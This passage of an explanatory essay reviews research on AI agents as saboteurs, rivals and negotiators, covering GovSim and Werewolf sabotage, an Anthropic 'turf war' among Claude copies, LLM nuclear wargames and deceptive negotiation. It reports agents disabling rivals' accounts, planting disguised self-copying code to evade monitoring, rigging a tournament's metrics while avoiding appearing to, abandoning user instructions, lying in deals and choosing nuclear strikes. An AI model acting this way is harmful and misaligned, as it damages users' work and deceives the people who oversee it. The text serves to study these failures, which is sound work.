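Honest agents may also make the same errors. When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model on a programming project at the same time, 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies that make the same choices will often make the same mistakes. Three honest agents with independent 5% error rates reach a wrong majority 0.7% of the time, but if they always err together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, no better than one agent alone. Worse, when three copies share a mistake, an agent that correctly contradicts them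 looks like the saboteur.

### One defector at a shared resource

A saboteur may also harm the group by taking more than its share. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues studied this using GovSim, the test in which language models share a resource such as a fishing lake. They put one uncooperative agent in each group of four and ran the simulation for up to 12 rounds. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote five plans for the uncooperative agent, discarded those that broke the rules, picked the best and revised it after every round.

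Their main finding is that cooperative groups kept the resource going for all 12 rounds, but a single uncooperative agent could make it collapse within one to seven rounds. The result for cooperative groups holds only for the two OpenAI models they tested.

| Model | Average rounds survived, all cooperative | Average rounds survived, one uncooperative | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, all cooperative | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, one uncooperative |
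|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

A saboteur can do little extra harm to a group that can't manage the resource anyway. The groups of Mistral 7B agents collapsed after one round whether or not they included a saboteur.

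The uncooperative agents followed six strategies, and some involved no concealment. One relied on open threats, and the greedy agent had instructions to be openly selfish. One of the greedy agent's plans was to take 25 units a round, while members of the successful groups averaged 10, and to announce, "I don't care about tomorrow. Today is what matters." The automatic scoring still gave this plan full marks for being hard to detect.

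Open greed was among the fastest ways to ruin the resource, while agents that lied about their intentions let it last longer. Failure to spot the culprit was therefore not the main reason these groups collapsed. Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not test any countermeasures, so their experiment doesn't show whether a group that could fine or exclude the greedy agent would have survived.

### Agents with a secret change of goal

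In *Even More Deception* by Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), agents play Werewolf, a party game in which six villagers try to find two hidden saboteurs, the werewolves. At night the werewolves eliminate a player, and by day everyone debates and votes on whom to exile. One villager, the Seer, learns one player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, protects one player from the werewolves.

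Players in Werewolf all expect the werewolves to lie. The experiment adds a traitor they don't expect by secretly changing one player's goal but not its role. That player either cares only about its own survival or wants its own team to lose. Four models played 30 games for each combination of role and goal.

The village won about 71% of games when no agent's goals were changed. A villager who cared only about surviving lowered the win rate by 14 percentage points on average, although the drop was statistically significant for only a few combinations of model and role. A villager who wanted the village to lose did more harm. This saboteur did the most harm as the Seer, the role the others depend on for information, cutting the win rate by as much as 57 points.

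The other players hardly noticed, and voted against the altered player about as often as before. The researchers asked them twice a day whether anyone was secretly working against their own team, and more than 90% of the answers were "none" for every model, role and goal.

The rules partly explain this. Votes are secret, and the game never reveals an eliminated player's role. If the Seer falsely calls someone a werewolf and the village exiles that player, nobody finds out that the accusation was false. Players therefore have very little evidence to base suspicion on, whereas the team in the earlier example could reach 97% suspicion because the bank's records exposed two lies.

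The altered players' secret actions revealed them much more clearly. With Qwen 3.5, one of the models, the Doctor protected itself 6% of the time under its normal goal and 38% of the time when it cared only about its own survival. Players that wanted their team to lose also voted markedly differently. An overseer with access to the votes and night actions would have had far better evidence than the players did.

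The altered players' public statements changed much less. Fauchard and colleagues converted each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that statements made under different goals overlapped heavily. This method would probably miss a lie that changes one name, since "I checked Anna and she is a werewolf" reads much the same whether or not it is true. The players' failure to find the traitor is better evidence that it was well hidden.

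A saboteur's position mattered in ordinary work too. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* by the blogger computationalphilosopher describes a team of six agents that had to write a scientific report on random networks. One agent's private briefing presented five distortions of the data as strict scientific standards, so the agent corrupted the study by trying to uphold those standards.

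When the saboteur ran simulations, its colleagues could check the results against theory, and they caught it. In one run they submitted an incomplete report rather than use its data. When the saboteur was the analyst, the auditor objected to an undocumented change in the numbers but approved it once the saboteur documented it. The auditor had checked whether the team recorded its methods, but not whether the methods made sense. When the saboteur was itself the auditor, the corrupted data remained to the end. These results are anecdotal, since there were only six sabotage runs, all on one small model.

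In *TAMAS*, a set of tests for attacks on groups of agents, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) use "Byzantine" for an agent that produces contradictory or nonsensical output. They note that such an agent is easier to detect than a persuasive one. Their usage is narrower than Lamport's, in which traitors could do anything, including behave perfectly until a critical moment. A group that passes a test with an agent producing nonsense may still be helpless against a persuasive saboteur.

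### Trusting a liar and ignoring a witness

In Anthropic's test with one liar among four scouts, Mythos 5 held up far better than the Sonnet models. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, and the other drops a scout as soon as two others contradict it. Newer models generally came closer to what a listener could achieve by working out who was lying.

More suspicion helps in this test, but it would do harm in another of Anthropic's experiments, a "hidden profile" task in which nobody lies. Four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all know favor the wrong option. The facts that favor the right one are split among them, so each agent knows something important that the others don't. To get the answer right, an agent has to speak up against the apparent consensus, and the others have to believe it.

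Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts favored the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence but failed to pool it. Agents either kept their own facts to themselves or gave in once the group had decided.

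If a developer responds to the first test by telling agents to distrust anyone who disagrees with the majority, the second problem will get worse, but telling them to give every lone dissenter the benefit of the doubt helps the liar. The drop from 75.4% to 59.1% after a warning alone about traitors suggests that even mildly encouraging suspicion can do serious harm.

Still, Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so an agent can get better at one without getting worse at the other. The two situations differ in a way that an agent can notice, since a lying scout contradicts others about something they have also seen, while a witness in the hidden-profile task adds a fact that nobody else has and that the others have no evidence against. Neither test includes the hardest case, a saboteur who invents such a fact. An agent that had learned to trust lone witnesses would be easy to fool this way. A test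 that mixed honest witnesses with saboteurs who invent facts would show whether Mythos 5 can tell them apart.

People seldom settle such cases by judgement alone. Courts discount testimony from those with something to gain, and a reputation for honesty is worth protecting because others remember lies. Anthropic notes that agents have no such institutions and meet each other without a reputation to lose. Suspicion rises from 77% to 97% only if someone kept a record of the first false report. If the agents watching the accounts start each night with no memory of the last, or the saboteur can come back under a new name, suspicion of the saboteur starts at 25% again every night.

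## Why agents with incompatible tasks fight instead of settling

Agents can come to treat one another as saboteurs even when none of them intended sabotage. This happened in an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of a Claude model, initially unaware of one another, each had to port the same server program to a different programming language.

### A turf war over one program

Anthropic got the idea for the experiment from behavior it had observed in real use of its agents. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. The target languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 with each model.

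An agent in this position might install its Rust version and later find a Go version running instead. Either a hostile intruder or a colleague with a different assignment could have made the change. The agents quickly concluded that an intruder was responsible. They wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' work, disabled the rivals' accounts, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work, some of which copied itself. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would not target it.

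This belief was false at first, but the sabotage soon made it true. An agent that found its account disabled had good evidence of an attack but couldn't easily tell whether its own countermeasures had provoked the attack.

Anthropic distinguishes four endings. An episode ended by force if one agent took away the others' access to the machine. It ended in passivity if all but one of the agents gave up and refused to take part. It ended in a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. In the remaining episodes, the agents were still fighting when time ran out.

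Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their episodes (about 118 of 120). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all. The company blog Hyrax reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force, figures it apparently read off Anthropic's chart. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually ended within two hours, whatever the outcome.

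The truces often began when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They left notes apologising, removed their harmful code, explained the clash and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a background program it had hidden from them.

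The Mythos models often locked the others out first, and in some episodes they then restored access and made peace, so a truce at the end doesn't mean the agents behaved well until then. One Mythos Preview agent considering a lockout called it "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable. As Anthropic notes, more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly, so skill at the work doesn't make agents better at getting along.

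In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict with a tournament. They built the program in each language, compared the versions' performance, and agreed that the winner would take over. In one episode, the Rust agent proposed the tournament after working out that Rust would probably win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others and still favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up their tasks gracefully.

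This was a far better ending than a lockout, but two of the three agents had now abandoned their instructions because of a contest nobody had asked for. A user might want Go because the company's engineers know it, and then the Rust version's speed would not matter. The agents could have found this out by asking. Anthropic counts such an episode as a truce, so the 98% measures how often the agents stopped fighting, not how often the users would have approved of the result.

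### What the design leaves open

All the models came from one developer, and in every episode the three opponents were copies of the same model. A Mythos 5 agent that offers a truce to another Mythos 5 agent faces an opponent that probably reasons as it does. If the opponent were a Sonnet 4.6 agent that kept fighting, the same offer might only give it time to lock the Mythos 5 agent out. Tests with mixed groups would show whether Mythos 5 is good at making peace in general or only with copies of itself. They would also be closer to ordinary use, where agents from different companies meet.

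Anthropic also did not vary how much the agents knew. An agent told beforehand that two colleagues had different instructions might never have suspected sabotage, in which case one extra sentence in the prompt would prevent most of the fighting. Or the agents might have fought anyway, because each still had its task to finish.

It's also unclear why the newer models did better. Anthropic suspects that making peace takes the ability to think about how others see the situation and to judge when to stop and defer to a human. It attributes the worst behavior of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a failure to consider other agents' goals. But it doesn't report whether it trained Mythos 5 to make truces. If Mythos 5 was trained to do so, the result would mainly show that such training works in a setting like this one, and other developers' equally capable models might still fight.

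### Years of mutual reverting on Wikipedia

Programs were undoing one another's work long before language models. Volunteers on Wikipedia run bots, programs that repair links, tidy pages and remove vandalism. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues examined edits from 2001 to 2010 and found pairs of bots that had reverted each other for years. On the English edition, reverts between bots averaged about 105 per bot over the ten years, compared with about three per person between human editors. Nobody had designed the bots to fight, and their owners often didn't know they were doing so.

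Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker replied later that year. They repeated the analysis, looked at what the bots had been doing, and concluded that most of the supposed fighting was routine maintenance. Suppose an editor renames an article, and a bot updates the pages that redirect to it. If another editor later restores the old name, a second bot changes those pages back. The second bot has undone the first bot's work, but each bot's edits were correct when it made them. Geiger and Halfaker also found some genuine conflicts, but these were rare.

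The reply is convincing for Wikipedia, because a revert shows only that a page returned to an earlier state. It doesn't refute Anthropic's result, which rests on more than a count of how often one version of the program replaced another. The agents also disguised their programs, disabled accounts and wrote down what they were trying to do, none of which is maintenance.

The bots also lacked a way to escalate. A bot that repairs links can repair the same link a thousand times, but it can't switch to disabling the other bot's account. An agent built on a language model can look for a new method when the old one fails, which makes it more useful than a bot but also makes its conflicts more dangerous.

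### How a costly fight can happen anyway

If a fight harms both sides, they could in principle agree on its likely result beforehand and avoid the harm. The political scientist James Fearon made this the starting point of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that a good explanation of a war has to show what kept the two sides from a deal that both would have preferred. Their conflicting interests aren't enough to explain it, because these also exist when sides settle.

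Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 15 by fighting, even if it wins. A can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from a fight, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Any split that gives A more than 45 and B more than 25 is better for both than fighting, so A's share can be anything between 45 and 75.

That range is 30 wide, which equals the two sides' combined cost of fighting. A deal saves that 30, which the sides can share. Suppose the prize is worth V, A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost A c and B d. Both sides then prefer a deal to fighting when A's share is between pV − c and pV + d. If A is stronger, it gets a larger share, but its strength doesn't affect whether a deal exists.

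Fearon described three ways in which this can fail. The table shows the smallest share that each side will accept.

| Situation | A's minimum | B's minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that A wins with probability 0.6 | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Each side overrates itself | 65 | 45 | 110 |
| Striking first wins with probability 0.8 | 65 | 65 | 130 |
| Nobody can divide the prize | 45 | 25 | 70, but one side must get 0 |

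#### Each side overrates itself

Suppose A thinks it will win with probability 0.8, while B gives itself a probability of 0.6. They can't both be right, since the two probabilities add up to 1.4. If the prize is 100 and each would lose 15 by fighting, A expects 80 − 15 = 65 from a fight and B expects 60 − 15 = 45. No split of the prize can give both what they expect from fighting, because that would take 110. Their excess confidence adds 40 to their combined expectations, which is more than the 30 they would save by not fighting.

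They could try to correct this by telling each other what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate. Say A is equally likely to be strong, winning 80% of its fights, or weak, winning 40%, and only A knows which. A strong A accepts no less than 65, and a weak A accepts 25. If B offers 65, it always avoids a fight and keeps 35. If B offers 25, a weak A accepts and B keeps 75, while a strong A fights and leaves B with 5 on average. The low offer brings B an average of 40, which is more than 35, so B makes it and they fight half the time. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

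#### Striking first is an advantage

Now suppose that both sides agree on the odds, but whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.8. If they settle on 50 each, either side could get 65 on average from a surprise attack, and each knows that the other could too. No split can give both sides 65, so every agreement leaves at least one of them with a reason to break it. With these costs, this happens whenever the side that attacks first has more than a 65% chance of winning.

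Both sides would be better off if they could bind themselves not to attack, but a promise alone doesn't bind them. Fearon called this a commitment problem. It can also arise without surprise attacks, if one side is getting weaker. Suppose A's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 now to 0.2 next year. Next year, B will have no reason to leave A more than 35, whatever it promised, so A does better by fighting now, which gets it 45 on average.

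#### Nobody can divide the prize

If the prize can't be divided, the side that gets nothing would rather fight. Fearon thought this seldom explains wars, because governments can usually add money or concessions on some other issue. A coin toss would also work in principle, since it gives each side 50 on average, more than either expects from a fight. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 45 or 25 from fighting, so a coin toss, too, works only if the loser can't go back on it.

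### Which failures fit the turf war

The program resembles a prize that the agents can't divide, because a program written entirely in Rust can't also be in Go. The comparison is imperfect, since the agents might have kept three versions running side by side, and asking the users could have removed the conflict altogether. But the agents couldn't use the usual solution, paying a rival to give up its task, because they had no money to offer.

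The tournament worked like the coin toss, except that the Rust agent had chosen a contest that favored Rust. With the numbers in Fearon's model, B should refuse any draw that gives it less than a 25% chance of winning, because it would do better by fighting. The Go and TypeScript agents agreed to a contest they were likely to lose and then accepted the result. Perhaps they misjudged their chances or cared more about ending the conflict fairly than about winning. We can't use the model to decide between these explanations, because it takes what each side wants as given.

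Striking first probably gave an agent an advantage as well. It could finish its work undisturbed once it had removed the others' access, and it risked losing its own access if it waited. This could explain why even models that sought peace began with a lockout. It is a conjecture, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the first agent to try a lockout prevailed. The agents that later restored the others' access also weren't acting as if they only wanted to win.

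If the conjecture is right, limiting what agents can do to one another should prevent some of the fighting. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler recommends giving agents only the permissions their task requires. An agent without the power to disable accounts could still replace another's version of the program, but it couldn't win outright by moving first.

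Overconfidence is the explanation that fits least well. The agents' false beliefs were about their rivals' aims, and nobody asked the agents how likely they thought they were to win. Mistakes about aims could still prevent a settlement, because an agent that takes its rivals for saboteurs won't expect them to keep a promise and so has no reason to make one itself.

Whether agents settle also depends on how much they lose by fighting, which may be little if they can restart a stopped program in seconds. If each side loses 1 instead of 15 by fighting, the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 30 to 2, and slight overconfidence is enough to eliminate it. Most of the harm in the turf war would fall on the users, whose program doesn't work while the agents fight over it. An agent that ignores this harm will see fighting as less harmful than it is for the people it works for.

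A larger gap in Fearon's model is that it explains why fighting was possible, but not why some AI models reached a truce more often than others. Every model that Anthropic tested faced the same program, permissions and conflict, yet Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and Opus 4.6 seldom did, so the difference must come from the models. Anderson points to training. He warns that as developers reward agents more aggressively for finishing their tasks, overeagerness could turn small mistakes into conflicts, even in settings meant to be cooperative. On this view, some of the agents fought because they were pursuing their tasks and treating everything in the way as an obstacle, not because they bargained badly.

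### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied conflicts with much higher imagined stakes. He had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

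On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. They also announced what they intended to do, but could do something else. Nine games had no time limit other than a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons, such as a strike on a military target, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Eight of the 30 options were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose one. The mildest option they chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7% of their choices.

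Threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. Opponents de-escalated after 18% of tactical nuclear strikes according to his main text, but 14% according to his appendix.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
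|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2's behavior differed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline it usually held back, using tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games. With a deadline it used them in all eight. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". A safety test with no deadline would have made this model look much more peaceful than it was. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some involving a threat to the nation's survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of the scenario.

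#### Fearon's failures in the prompts

Payne's models had good reason to distrust each other's announcements. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. For choices between a nuclear test explosion and a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adapt to it.

Claude made a similar mistake about GPT-5.2. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won. This is close to the overconfidence in Fearon's first failure, since Claude underestimated its opponent.

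The scenarios Payne gave the models contained the other failures. In one prompt, the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate" and the side that hesitates faces annihilation. Another described a competition for minerals in which the winner would take everything. Two more described a declining power and its rising challenger. Even careful human players who believed the prompts would have found it hard to reach a settlement in any of these situations.

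The scoring made settling even harder. On each turn, the side that chose the more violent option generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' choices was wider. A side that gained enough territory won. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but deaths didn't count in the score. Payne writes that one side's gain is the other's loss, so no deal could improve both sides' scores. He finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that no model ever made a concession, but under these rules a concession usually meant losing territory. The models couldn't see the numbers behind the options, though they could see territory change hands after each turn.

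But the rules didn't force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a story about a test of alliances, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran for all 40 turns. In the same story, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack and finished in 16 turns. As in the turf war, different models behaved differently in the same conflict.

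#### Accidents and objections

Payne also built in accidents. Any choice at the nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more violent, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes and described them as strictly limited to military targets.

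The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne plays down the accidents in places. He reports them several times, but he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the highest level, though it never chose to. The post adds that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to respond when it learned what had happened. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the 95% figure, which concerns tactical weapons.

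Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, and that a game between language models only produces data about language models. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, but they express their doubts in private meetings that aren't in any model's training data.

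This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain the differences between the models. All three developers presumably trained on much the same literature, yet GPT-5.2 was far more restrained than Claude when it had no deadline. Payne hypothesizes that later stages of training could account for this, but he has no access to the details of that training.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the US nuclear weapons lab Lawrence Livermore, suspect that the game itself causes the escalation. In their own wargame, AI players led two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used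 nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so chance could explain some of the difference. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players could start without an assigned goal, and they described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. Players given a list with many violent options may infer that violence is expected. League and Dawson acknowledge that they don't know which change mattered.

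If assigned goals are the main cause, the problem extends well beyond wargames, because people nearly always give an agent a goal. In the turf war, each agent's goal was to move the program to a target language. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one story, varying only whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a list. In a similar test of the turf war, half the agents could be told only to move the program to Rust, while the other half could also be told why the user wants this and what should give way if it conflicts with someone else's work.

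## How opposed agents reach agreements and keep them

The agents that made truces in Anthropic's turf war could have broken them at any time. When no court or owner can enforce an agreement between opponents, it lasts only if each side expects to do worse by breaking it. Agents can create this expectation by dealing with each other repeatedly, or by binding themselves in a way the other side can check.

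Game theorists usually study agreements between opposed agents with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two agents chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating might mean leaving the other agent's work alone, and defecting might mean sabotaging it.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. In a single meeting both therefore defect and get 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

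### The chance of another round

Now suppose that after every round there is a chance δ that the two agents play again. Both follow a rule of permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. An agent that defects against this rule gains 2 at once, and then loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + ..., which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when

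2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, so δ ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.5 the agents can expect one more round on average, and the loss in that round cancels the gain from defecting. Permanent defection by both sides is also an equilibrium no matter how likely another round is, so a long future makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If an agent defects by locking its rival out of a shared machine, there is no next round, so δ is close to zero for that choice even if both agents will be running for months. Limits on what agents can do to one another therefore help preserve a truce as well as prevent the first attack.

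A known last round can also destroy cooperation. If both agents know they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the tenth. Since both will defect in the tenth, neither can punish a defection in the ninth, and the same argument works back to the first. Two agents that reason this way get 10 each over the ten rounds instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating. People in experiments often cooperate until near the end, because the argument requires each player to be sure the other will follow it all the way. Still, an agent that knows when its task will end, or when its owner will shut it down, has less reason to keep its word as that time approaches.

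Anthropic briefly reports a failure of this kind in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't say whether the agents knew the number of rounds, so a known ending is only one possible cause. It presents the case as an example of how similar its agents are. That similarity could have helped them, because two agents that are certain to make the same choice can only get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. If they knew this, they would have a good reason to cooperate.

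### Misread moves

Permanent retaliation deters defection at the lowest value of δ, the chance of another round, but a single misunderstanding ends cooperation forever. Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for two prisoner's dilemma tournaments around 1980, and tit-for-tat won both. Because it punishes each defection only once, an opponent can alternate between defecting and accepting the punishment, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This is no better than steady cooperation if δ is at least 2/3.

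Tit-for-tat has trouble with errors too. Suppose agents A and B have both been cooperating, and B misreads one of A's moves as a defection. In the next round B retaliates while A, having seen only cooperation, cooperates. In the round after that, A copies B's defection and B copies A's cooperation. They alternate between scoring 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 instead of 3, until another error occurs. The next error may restore mutual cooperation or lead both to defect. With occasional errors over a long game, they spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the table and average 2.25, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

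Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that the remedy is to forgive some defections at random. If the rule forgives too many, however, agents gain by defecting. An agent that defects once gains 2, then loses 3 if its opponent retaliates. If the opponent retaliates with probability 2/3, the average loss is also 2. With these payoffs, a player can therefore forgive at most one defection in three, and only if another round is almost certain. If the chance of another round is 0.9, the limit is about one in four.

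When two agents each forgive a third of the defections they see, a misread move leads to two more defections on average before they return to cooperation. If each agent misreads 1% of the other's moves, each averages about 2.98 points a round.

Software agents often can't tell an accident from an attack. If they retaliate against everything that looks like an attack, one mistake can start a feud between agents that would otherwise have remained at peace.

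### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's main human example in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) is the Western Front in the First World War. Drawing on the historian Tony Ashworth's research, he described how soldiers in quiet sectors avoided killing one another without any formal agreement. The same small units faced each other for weeks across fixed lines, so they could expect many more encounters. Each side left the other's ration carts alone because it needed its own to get through. Gunners fired at the same place at the same hour, so the enemy knew when to take cover.

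The soldiers also made sure the other side knew what would happen if the arrangement broke down. Snipers showed their skill by shooting at one spot on a wall until they made a hole. When shells hit a British position during a quiet period, a German soldier called across to apologise and blamed the Prussian artillery. Like forgiveness, an apology of this kind stops an accident from setting off reprisals.

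Headquarters on both sides wanted the soldiers to fight, but could hardly tell harmless shelling from shelling meant to kill. They could check whether a raid on enemy trenches had taken place, because a successful raid brought back prisoners and a failed one left casualties. Axelrod argued that regular raids ended the truces, since neither side could then know what to expect from the other.

The statistician Andrew Gelman objected that the soldiers may not have been in a prisoner's dilemma. Shooting exposed a soldier to return fire and brought him little immediate benefit, so he may have preferred quiet whatever the enemy did. If so, the truces need much less explanation, and the question is instead how the commanders got anyone to fight. Similarly, an AI agent that prefers not to sabotage others will keep a truce without any threat of retaliation, so a truce between AI agents is weak evidence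 that reciprocity works.

### Deals that nothing enforces

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such deals in a board game based on *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two of the four regions. A player can start one private conversation per turn and offer a pact, information or troops, but the rules don't enforce any promise. The agents ran on six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

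Negotiating helped even though the agreements weren't binding. Agents with no special instructions won 22.2% of their games, while agents that couldn't negotiate won 12.3%. The agents kept about 70% of their agreements, but those instructed to deal with only one opponent kept 77%. This increase was statistically significant and fits the theory of repeated games, because a broken promise does more damage when there is only one partner to lose. However, these agents won 16.7% of their games, which was not significantly different from the 22.2% won by agents with no special instructions.

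When O'Neill and colleagues told an agent to deceive where necessary, the share of its negotiations that included a deceptive message rose from 21% to 83%, and its win rate rose to 32.7%. The agent still kept 62% of its agreements, so it was mostly choosing when to lie. Another group of agents, which was told to bargain harder but given no instruction to lie, had a win rate of 30.9%.

The game's design favours a well-timed betrayal. The game ends when somebody wins, so nobody can punish a betrayal that wins it, and players don't remember previous games. In one game, an agent forgave, or pretended to forgive, an ally's betrayal. It accepted the ally's troops, then attacked the ally and won on turn 17. A player with a lasting reputation might gain less from deception.

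Forty people also played, each against three agents. They won 41.5% of their games, about the same as the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 44.6%. People kept 65.4% of their agreements, compared with 70.2% for the average agent, a difference that could easily be chance. They were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the results don't support the abstract's broader claim that they were significantly less reliable than language models in general.

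### Teaching an opponent to cooperate, or to lose

Reciprocity protects an agent only if the agent retaliates. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to exploit the way another copy learned. After each 20-round game of prisoner's dilemma, the victim updated itself to earn more, assuming its opponent's behavior would stay the same. The other copy, the shaper, updated itself only after five such games, so it learned how its own moves changed the victim over time.

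Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, and each got 1.00 per round. Against a shaper, the ordinary learner got 0.10, while the shaper got 3.96, close to the maximum in this version of the game. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept the victim cooperating, and then slowly cut back further. The victim would have earned far more by always defecting. Its prompt included the previous round's moves, so it could have learned to retaliate, but it never did.

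The same method can lead both sides to a better result when their interests allow it. In a stag hunt, two players get the most if both hunt a stag, but a player that hunts a hare is safe whatever the other does. Two ordinary learners usually ended up hunting hares and averaged 1.30. When one of the two was a shaper, both learned to hunt stags and got 3.96 each. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the shaper's own highest payoff came from mutual cooperation, the ordinary learner got 2.86 instead of 1.00.

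Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which answered with a single word and couldn't talk to its opponent. The attack also requires a victim that keeps learning from its encounters with the attacker. Most deployed models don't update their weights this way, though agents that remember past dealings may learn similarly. An owner who lets an agent learn from negotiations should at least compare its results with those of a simple rule such as tit-for-tat.

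### Programs that read each other's code

A promise is easier to trust if one can read the mind that made it. People can't do this, but programs can come close. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how two programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma by reading each other's code before they act. Both owners submit the same program:

1. Read the other program's code.
2. If it is identical to this program's code, cooperate.
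3. Otherwise, defect.

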